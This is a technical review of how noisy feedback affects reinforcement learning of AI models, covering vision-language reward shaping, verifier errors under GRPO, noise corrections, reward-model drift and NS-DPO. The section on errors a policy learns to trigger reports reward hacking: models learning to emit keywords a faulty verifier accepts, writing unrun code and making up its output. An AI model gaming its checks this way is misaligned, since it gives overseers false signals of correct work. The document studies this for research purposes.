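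Real models partly repeat their mistakes. When Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate the same images ten times, the ratings were mostly stable, but only 65% of those on the drawer task were correct. Many of the errors probably recurred, and more repeats would only have made those errors look more certain. Repetition did help with Mixtral, a language model that ranked 60% to 76% of grid-world pairs correctly. In all four environments Lin tried, using five answers per pair instead of one led to faster learning and higher returns.

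Lin's reward resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee because there is no underlying task reward. The changes in score add up to the final score minus the initial one, so an agent can earn more by ending in a state that the language model overrates. In Hopper, the prompt asked for a comparison of speeds, and Lin suspects that weaker models rewarded going faster when the robot needed to move forward without falling. With those models, using the score directly as the reward worked better.

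### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, does keep the guarantee that even a wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged. It trains a model on image comparisons much as RL-VLM-F does, but uses its output $r(s)$ as a potential:

$$\Phi(s)=0.9\,\sigma(r(s))$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and final states have a potential of zero. The potential therefore stays below 1, which is the reward the environment gives for each step the object spends in its goal position.

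VLM-PBRS needs that reward from the environment, whereas RL-VLM-F was designed to work without it. For a fair comparison, Müller and Kudenko added the environment's reward to RL-VLM-F's. The two methods did about equally well on the window and microwave tasks. On the button, burner and light switch tasks, RL-VLM-F's reward interfered with learning, while VLM-PBRS did better than the environment's reward alone. On the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, VLM-PBRS still did slightly better than the environment's reward alone, and RL-VLM-F did worse.

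Müller and Kudenko then measured the effect of label accuracy on the door task by replacing the vision-language model with a script. The script picks the image in which the door is closer to its goal position or, if the door is in the same place in both, the one in which the gripper is closer to the handle. It then flips each label with a fixed probability. They varied this probability to set the accuracy level, going as high as 1, where every label is wrong, and did 20 runs at each level.

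Agents generally learned faster with more accurate labels, with a visible improvement from 60% accuracy upwards. Below 50%, most labels mark the worse image as better, so the bonuses encourage the agent to keep away from the open door. Agents trained with these labels tended to start out worse than agents that had only the environment's reward, but they still learned to open the door, even when every label was wrong.

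Müller and Kudenko also report that, at every accuracy level, agents trained with the labels outperformed those trained on the environment's reward alone, presumably later in training. They suggest that even misdirected bonuses made the agents explore more efficiently. One possible mechanism is a small penalty for every step. With the discount of 0.99 used here, a constant potential of 0.45 reduces the reward by 0.0045 per step, which lowers the estimated value of actions the agent has already tried and makes others look better. Memory size may also have contributed. By default, agents with shaping kept their last 200,000 steps for training, while agents without it kept 1,000,000, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the labels.

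The experiment supports the guarantee when bonuses consistently led agents the wrong way. It doesn't measure how much protection shaping adds, because no agents used the same faulty labels directly as a reward. It also didn't include errors tied to one kind of image, which could send an agent to a particular dead end. Agents can also solve the door task by chance. In a task where they almost never reach the goal on their own, bonuses that lead them away from it could keep them from ever receiving the reward that would correct the mistake.

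## Marking errors by verifiers of language model answers

When a language model trains on mathematics or programming, its feedback usually comes from a verifier, which compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs the program against tests. Verifiers make mistakes, as do people and vision-language models when they give feedback. A checker that compares text may reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, and a faulty program may pass because no test triggers the fault.

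*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors. Checkers that compare an answer with a reference err mostly by rejecting right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. The error rate depends heavily on the settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of reference answers rewritten in equivalent forms. Test suites and model judges more often accept wrong answers. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found only about half of such programs to be wrong.

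### How GRPO turns marks into updates

GRPO, the algorithm on which MulFeRL builds, is short for group relative policy optimisation and is the usual way to train on these marks. The verifier gives each of the model's answers to a question a mark $r$ of 1 or 0. If $m$ is the average mark in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is

$$A=\frac{r-m}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Clipping limits how far one update can move the policy, and many designs add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

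The advantages in a group of eight show what a single mistake does.

| Right answers in the group | Verifier's mistake | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Accepts one wrong answer | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 2 | Rejects one right answer | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | None | — | 0 |
| 0 | Accepts one wrong answer | +2.65 | −0.38 |

In the second row, the wrong answer gets the same boost as the two right ones. The mistake in the last row is worse because it gives a wrong answer the largest boost possible in a group of eight, when the group would otherwise have had no effect on the model.

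### Why the signal shrinks by J

Let $f_+$ be the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and $f_-$ the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. A right answer then gets an average mark of $1-f_-$, and a wrong answer gets $f_+$. The difference is

$$J=(1-f_-)-f_+=1-f_+-f_-$$

With a perfect verifier, the average reward for right answers is 1 higher than for wrong answers. Random errors multiply this difference by $J$, the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Training depends only on this difference, because subtracting the group's mean removes whatever reward right and wrong answers have in common. If both error rates equal $e$, then $J=1-2e$, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink the update from comparisons. The verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally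 often when $J=0$, and accepts wrong answers more often when $J$ is negative.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy marks. On a hard question that the model gets right 10% of the time, a perfect verifier gives a gap of $1/0.3$, or 3.3. With 20% false negatives and no false positives, $J$ is 0.8 and the gap is 2.9. With 20% false positives and no false negatives, $J$ is still 0.8, but the gap drops to 1.8, because the false positives outnumber the right answers and add a lot of variance. On easy questions, false negatives do more harm.

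*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on clean and deliberately corrupted marks. Its average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with clean marks, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. Each figure averages only three runs, so the 0.6-point loss from false negatives may be chance.

### Two verifiers on MATH-500

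Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, counted the mistakes two verifiers made on 500 answers to MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. The answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model, before any reinforcement learning. A rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers (10.4% of the 500) and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 81 right answers (16.2%) and accepted 168 wrong ones (33.6%).

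Subtracting these percentages from 1 gives the share of answers that each verifier marked correctly, 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the model, rather than $J$. To find $J$, we divide the false negatives by the number of right answers and the false positives by the number of wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52% on MATH-500 in the same paper, so suppose that 260 of the 500 answers were right.

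| | Rule checker | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 52 of 260 (20%) | 81 of 260 (31%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 of 240 (0%) | 168 of 240 (70%) |
| Marks that were correct | 90% | 50% |
| $J$ | 0.80 | −0.01 |

The model verifier's marks were about as informative as coin tosses. Its $J$ is at most 0.04 for any split between right and wrong answers.

A verifier's $J$ also depends on the answers it marks. One of the wrong answers that the model verifier accepted was a long string of empty answer boxes. Untrained models produce a fair amount of such junk, and a trained model might produce much less, so a $J$ measured before training can be far off later. Some model verifiers are strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, for a $J$ of 0.59. The wrong answers it was tested on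 were artificially corrupted, so they may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues treat the model as choosing among several recurring ways of reasoning, some of which lead to wrong answers. If $J$ is positive, right answers have the higher advantage on average at every step, so the share of wrong answers falls to zero. If $J$ is zero, the share drifts, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Marking errors should therefore affect how fast the model learns but not the end result, as long as $J$ stays above zero.

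Their experiments on programming tasks reproduced the predicted boundary at $J=0$. They also show how much a slowdown can lower the score when training time is limited. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the score was 20.8 with clean marks. At $J=0.3$, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether it matters which errors occur together. They trained models on 374 MBPP exercises with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They flipped test results in four ways, each at a rate of 10%. The table gives the best average reward on 90 other exercises, scored with uncorrupted tests.

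| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean marks) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| A single result for a single answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping results for single answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while flipping whole groups lowered them by less than one point. The single-answer settings had only one or two runs each. Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group flips more thoroughly on Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the drop was under 1 point at flip rates up to 20%, about 2 points at 30%, and large from 40%. The margins of error are wide. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

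Reversing every mark in a group is a mild error because it changes only the sign of each advantage $A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$, which still points the right way when $p < 1/2$. If all the answers in a group are wrong, reversing the marks labels them all correct, and the model still learns nothing because the marks are equal.

Single flips do affect those groups. If each mark has a 10% chance of being flipped, a group of eight wrong answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one false positive, which gets an outsized boost. These boosts land on random wrong answers and cancel out in the long run, but they make every update noisier. Groups with identical marks are common. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) sampled eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics questions from a small Qwen model, and all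 eight got the same mark in roughly 65% of the groups. Plesner and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the direction of their result.

Their noise was also easier to tolerate because they redrew the flips each time the model was given an exercise. A group whose marks were reversed once would probably be marked correctly the next time, whereas a checker that cannot parse fractions rejects them every time.

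### Labels that are wrong every time

A reference answer can be wrong, in which case even a perfect checker can mark answers incorrectly. Some earlier work suggested that wrong reference answers hardly matter. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reference answers that were all wrong, taken from the model's own mistakes, and its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of what it reached when trained on correct ones.

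Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 reference answers that were supposed to be wrong and found that 8 were right. Some questions had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each question, compared the "wrong" labels with these lists, and had a second model judge the labels that passed. They also inspected samples by hand and found no errors in the last hundred. They removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 questions whose labels really were wrong.

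Training on that set gave lower accuracy than training on clean labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, the last two being American mathematics competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. When Zhu and Kang used random labels instead, the model's accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its level before training.

Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. "Destructive" fairly describes the upper end of that range, but the loss at 10% is about the size that Plesner and colleagues found for mild noise.

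Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes made by people. Human annotators wrote the reference queries in BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into SQL database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples and corrected 372 (62%), with a second person verifying every correction. Across five base models, models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. This is probably the most practically relevant result in the dispute, because the errors weren't introduced for the experiment.

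### How far the findings can be reconciled

Gupta and Joshi argue that accounting for the type of error, the model and the training setup resolves most of the conflict. I find their case convincing for the type of error but incomplete for the model and the training setup.

A wrong label differs from a flipped mark. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the other 30% of the time.

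| Source of the marks | Right answer | Favourite wrong answer | Other wrong answers | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | 0% |
| All marks flipped | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted | 100% |
| Favourite wrong answer as label | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected | 70% |
| Random number as label | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | 30% |

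A 50% rate therefore means different things in the two literatures. If half the marks are flipped at random, $J$ is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. If half the labels are wrong, the other half still give a clean signal, and most wrong answers are still rejected even when the label is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which a model's own majority answer served as the label. At the start of training, only 37% of those labels were right, but 92% of the resulting marks were correct.

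The measured losses fit this reading, and the two sides' results differ much less than their papers' titles suggest. In work by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the marks were flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean marks, and learned nothing when they were flipped on 50%. Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when half its labels were wrong.

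Differences between models are harder to explain. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment when 30% of the marks were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that noise level ($J = 0.4$). Qwen models can depart from the theory in the opposite direction, improving even when the marks carry no information. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse.

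Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. That is a serious problem for this literature, because 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy use a Qwen model. It is less of a problem for Zhu and Kang, who found similar losses on AIME and AMC, which both included contests published after the model's last update.

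In some training setups, marking errors can permanently lower the accuracy a model reaches, rather than only delay it. Without group normalisation, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the model's starting odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the model starts out right 20% of the time and $\beta=0.25$, the best it can reach is 93% with perfect marks ($J=1$) and 65% with $J=0.5$, however long training lasts. This ceiling hardly matters in most runs, which use a much weaker penalty (Cai and colleagues set it to 0.001).

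Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in a study that used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the result under noise by about 6 points. Because the studies differ in so many respects at once, the synthesis compares only the direction of their results and can't separate how much of any gap comes from the errors and how much from the setup.

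### Backward and forward corrections

If a designer knows the two error rates, it seems natural to undo their effect. Cai and colleagues propose two ways. The backward correction replaces each mark $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-f_+}{1-f_+-f_-}$$

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. A right answer then averages $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$, and a wrong one averages $0.1\times1.29-0.9\times0.14=0$, as with a perfect verifier. The correction uses the same idea as the corrected preference loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, but with a separate rate for each kind of error. It has the same weakness, because dividing by a small $J$ magnifies the noise.

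The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $f_-$. It weights the update for an accepted answer by $f_-$ and for a rejected one by $f_- - 1$, which are 0.2 and −0.8 here. Right answers then get an average weight of $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, and wrong ones get $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$, which is $-J$. The model learns by making wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for the right ones.

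To estimate the false-negative rate, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of the rule checker's rejections to TinyV, a small language model that acts as a second verifier. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. If TinyV overturns 15 of the 60 rejections it checks, that suggests about 150 false negatives among the 600, and a rate of $150/(150+400)$, or 27%. The estimate assumes that the rule checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right.

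The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV's overturned verdicts count as rewards, without any correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule checker | Model judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
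| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the plain rule checker's result. Gains were much larger with artificial errors. In one test, the checker passed 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right answers, depending on their format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3 to 17.6 without correction but rose to 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one. The theory of Rad and colleagues does not predict that fall, since $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format.

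It is not obvious why the corrections work so well. Both only rescale the marks or shift them by a constant. A constant shift has no effect on the average update, and rescaling acts like a change in the learning rate. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalisation would cancel both the shift and the rescaling, so they train on the corrected values without it. Removing the normalisation changes the algorithm in other ways. For example, a group of eight rejected answers normally has no effect, but the forward correction makes all eight less likely.

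Some of the gain may therefore come from dropping the normalisation. A run that dropped it but left the marks uncorrected would settle the question, but the artificial-noise comparison does not include one. Performance also barely changed when Cai and colleagues set the false-negative rate in the forward correction anywhere from 10% to 30%, with a true rate of 20%. They present this as robustness, but the same result would be expected if the exact rate contributed little to the gain.

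*Noise-corrected GRPO* describes another correction based on estimated flip rates. It reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and up to 1.5 in code when reward models mark the answers.

### Errors that a single rate cannot describe

Both corrections by Cai and colleagues assume that an answer's chance of being marked wrongly depends only on whether the answer is right. Wrong labels break that assumption because the errors occur on particular questions. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction and four other improved algorithms with half the labels wrong, and none did appreciably better than plain GRPO. Errors tied to wording or format also leave a bias that the corrections can't remove, and a policy that learns to trigger such errors can make that bias worse.

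Errors within a group also tend to occur together. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between the errors on eight answers to the same question. Using a standard formula from survey research, the eight marks are worth

$$\frac{8}{1+7\times0.53}\approx1.7$$

independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, and about 0.5 to 0.7 for fractions, square roots and symbolic expressions. If a checker can't read a square root, it will probably reject all the right answers to a question that calls for one. Part of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the question, which Xin did not separate out.

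Averaging over more answers does little about errors like these. A low overall error rate doesn't help with the questions they affect either. If the checker rejects every answer in the group, the model learns nothing from that question, however often it comes up. The whole-group flips of Plesner and colleagues were also perfectly correlated, but they did little harm because they varied from one encounter with a question to the next.

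The more direct remedy is to fix the wrong marks. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, using the verifier TinyV to recover wrongly rejected answers raised average accuracy from 51.8 to 54.5. Cai and colleagues gained less from TinyV, and appealing rejections to it without correction did worse than using the rule checker alone on three of four models. They sent TinyV only a tenth of the rejections, so two identical correct answers could get different marks if it checked only one of them.

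## Feedback that changes during training

A verifier's $J$ and a reward model's accuracy can both fall during training as the policy's answers change. People's preferences can also change, which makes old labels out of date.

### Errors that a policy learns to trigger

A policy can learn to cause marking errors that follow a pattern, but not random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to a perfect verifier to see which ones a policy would exploit. They used a variant of GRPO to train two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models answered about 20% of problems correctly before training. The table gives their accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

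| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

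Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers, which gives a $J$ of 0.5, lowered the models' accuracy by 3 to 6 points. The "python" rule destroyed their accuracy, even though its false-positive rate can be very low at the start of training, which puts $J$ close to 1.

The two keywords had such different effects because each is associated with a different way of answering. Under the "Certainly" rule, the policy learned to open with that word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. Under the "python" rule, it learned to write code that nobody ran and to make up its output.

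With "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising because the verifier ended up accepting nearly everything. Most groups then got identical marks, so the policy learned nothing from them. The same thing happened with the verifier that accepted answers within 10% of the right one, which was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50.

### How often the trigger occurs and how much it pays

A policy can only reinforce a trigger that it sometimes produces. A version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the rule did it no harm. For triggers that do occur, Egashira and colleagues measure how good the answers containing them are. The conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ is

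$$C(t)=\text{average of } A^* \text{ over the answers that contain } t$$

where $A^*$ is an answer's advantage when a perfect verifier does the marking. A positive $C(t)$ means that answers with the trigger are right more often than the others in their group.

They then did about 60 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs showed the pattern.

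| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct arithmetic, and accuracy then levelled off. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" both tended to occur in worse answers, but only "reason step by", the more frequent of the two, came to dominate the outputs. The model trained with it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

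The reward from using the trigger also depends on how reliably it works. Suppose answers with the trigger are always wrong and the verifier accepts them with probability $p$. Their average reward is $p$, while the average reward for honest answers is the policy's accuracy, which starts near 0.2. If $p=1$, the trigger always gives a higher average reward. If $p=0.8$, it does so only until accuracy reaches 80%, and if $p=0.5$, only until accuracy reaches 50%.

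This matches what happened when Egashira and colleagues made the "python" rule less reliable. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy fell towards zero but began to recover after about step 100. When it worked half the time, neither model exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but the lower reward from exploiting the rule is a better explanation, because conditional advantage is calculated from perfect marks and so doesn't change with the trigger's reliability.

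A policy can add "Certainly" to an honest answer without making it worse, so using that trigger raises its expected reward at any $p$ above zero. Making the trigger less reliable improved accuracy but did not produce the same sharp change.

False negatives did less harm because the policy still had to answer correctly to earn a reward. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. If the verifier had rejected every answer on some subject, regardless of form, the policy could not have learned anything about that subject.

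Where accuracy had levelled off, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step recovered most of the lost accuracy. The policy usually kept using the trigger, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and had no effect, and the policy learned from the perfect one. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step, which removes much of the saving from using a faulty one.

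These faults were artificial and the task was simple, but policies also find errors in real verifiers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 mathematics runs collapsed after the policy found wrong answers that a language model accepted. Training the language model on such answers cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses, though a new search still found wrong answers that it accepted. Other false positives stay harmless. In another study they cite, incomplete program tests raised the reward during training by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on other problems, and the errors didn't grow over 800 steps.

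### Better policies make less obvious mistakes

A verifier can get worse even if the policy never finds a trigger. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models mark one another's answers without reference answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. $J$ can't exceed the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, so it was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's answers.

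Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. A stronger model might overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looked sound. Zhou and colleagues made the comparison fairer by measuring rejection rates only on problems that every model sometimes got wrong.

A stronger policy also makes fewer mistakes, which partly offsets the verifier's decline. Suppose a policy improves from 40% to 80% accuracy while the share of wrong answers the verifier rejects falls from 68% to 17%. Of every 100 answers, the verifier would wrongly accept about 19 at first and 17 later, even though the number of wrong answers would fall from 60 to 20.

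Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than one model during training, so Gupta and Joshi treat the same decline in verifiers that have a reference answer as a hypothesis. The evidence is more direct for other kinds of feedback. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a model earned reward for agreeing with its own majority answer. Over 260 steps, the share of correct marks fell from about 80% to 48% while the reward kept rising. In another study, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training, but a strong judge showed no such trend.

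### Why a reward model fitted to early answers misjudges later ones

Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 60 words and shorter ones beyond that. If the starting policy writes summaries of 20 to 50 words, a simple reward model can learn that longer is better and be right about every comparison in its data. Training then pushes the policy to write 100-word summaries, which the reward model wrongly scores above 60-word ones.

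*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) fitted a reward to distinguish human demonstrations from a model's answers. When that reward was frozen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words) and moved away from the demonstrations. Refitting the reward to the model's current answers suppressed the growth, even though length remained one of the reward's eight features.

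More comparisons of the early answers might not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model is usually too simple to match human judgement on every answer. The reward model that best fits the starting policy's answers therefore generally isn't the one that best fits later answers. As a result, the policy may not reach the best behaviour even with unlimited data and training.

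### Reweighting old comparisons

One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) does this for language models by alternating updates to the reward model and the policy. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons, which saves the cost of new labels. They give each comparison of answers A and B an importance weight:

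$$w=\frac{\pi(A)\,\pi(B)}{\pi_0(A)\,\pi_0(B)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The starting policy produces this pair with probability $\pi_0(A)\,\pi_0(B)$, so multiplying by $w$ counts the pair as often as the current policy would produce it. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. The calculation assumes people would still give the same label.

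Refitting the reward model after every policy update would cost too much, so the method works in stages:

1. Fit the reward model to comparisons of the starting policy's answers, and train the policy on 100,000 answers.
2. Compute the weights and refit the reward model to the same comparisons.
3. Reset the network that estimates future reward, and make the KL penalty measure distance from the current policy instead of the starting one.
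4. Train the policy on another 100,000 answers, then return to step 2 if a further stage is planned.

In the experiments, a large reward model replaced human judges, both labelling the training comparisons and judging the final answers against reference answers. The table gives win rates, with three stages for the corrected method. Standard training used PPO, except on Pythia 6.9B, where it used GRPO.

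| Task | Model | DPO | Standard training | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the other rows shows a single run. The gains on summaries are large, but much of the improvement may come from the new KL penalty. In a separate single-run test with Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

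The weights themselves could only have had a small effect on the language models. Importance weights for long texts vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A comparison that should count a million times as much as another then counts only 1.4% more. A power of 0.03, which preserves more of the difference between weights, gave a win rate of 72.2%, compared with 74.3% for 0.001.

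An experiment on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions gives better evidence for reweighting. It used the weights without flattening them. Standard training improved the true reward at first and then made it worse, while the corrected method came close to the best possible reward in three stages.

Ackermann and colleagues state as a limitation that the method needs the starting policy's probability for every answer in the comparisons, so it can't use preference data from models whose probabilities are unknown. Reweighting also can't supply missing information. If no summary in the data is longer than 50 words, no weights can show that people dislike 100-word summaries. The paper's error bound reflects this because it grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

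*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tries to adapt the reward model to the changing policy with less computation, by feeding the policy's internal activations into the reward model. It reports better performance with little added computation.

### Discounting old preferences

A reward model can also go out of date because people change their minds. Ordinary DPO ignores when each comparison was made and assumes that one fixed reward explains them all. If people preferred A last year and prefer B now, DPO treats the conflict as random noise, as it would a labeling mistake. If 80% of the labels are old, it learns an 80% preference for A. A filter like RIME's could make this worse by discarding the new labels, because they contradict the majority.

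Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose NS-DPO, short for non-stationary DPO, which they first released in 2024. It multiplies the DPO loss for each comparison by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $t$ is the period in which someone made the comparison, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The most recent comparisons have a weight of 1. Suppose the data cover 100 equal periods and everyone's preference reverses for the last 20.

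| Discount $\gamma$ | Weight on the new preference | Periods' worth of data if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 20% | 100 |
| 0.95 | 65% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 19 |

The last column shows that discounting makes the average noisier. At $\gamma=0.95$, a discounted average over 100 periods of stable preferences is about as noisy as an equally weighted average over 39. A lower $\gamma$ makes the average follow changes faster, but also lets a few recent mistakes distort it more.

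Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2 7B with simulated drift. For sudden changes, they labelled earlier comparisons with one reward model and later ones with another. When most labels changed and the change came late, NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods that ignore time. For gradual changes, they used survey data to shift preferences from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO was more than 60% accurate, compared with about 55% for the methods that ignore time. Adding the date to the prompt of ordinary DPO barely helped. With no drift, NS-DPO matched DPO, so the loss of precision was too small to matter with 10,000 comparisons.

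In one set of tests, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which a designer usually wouldn't know. But in a smaller synthetic test, accuracy stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, so a rough guess may be enough. All these results measure how well the trained model predicts preferences, not how good its answers are. The method also needs dated comparisons.

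Their theory covers a simplified class of policies and bounds the shortfall in reward by a term proportional to $\sqrt{B}/n^{1/4}$, where $B$ is the total drift and $n$ is the number of comparisons. More data therefore improves the guarantee only if $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. If preferences drift at a steady rate, the bound gets worse as more comparisons are collected.

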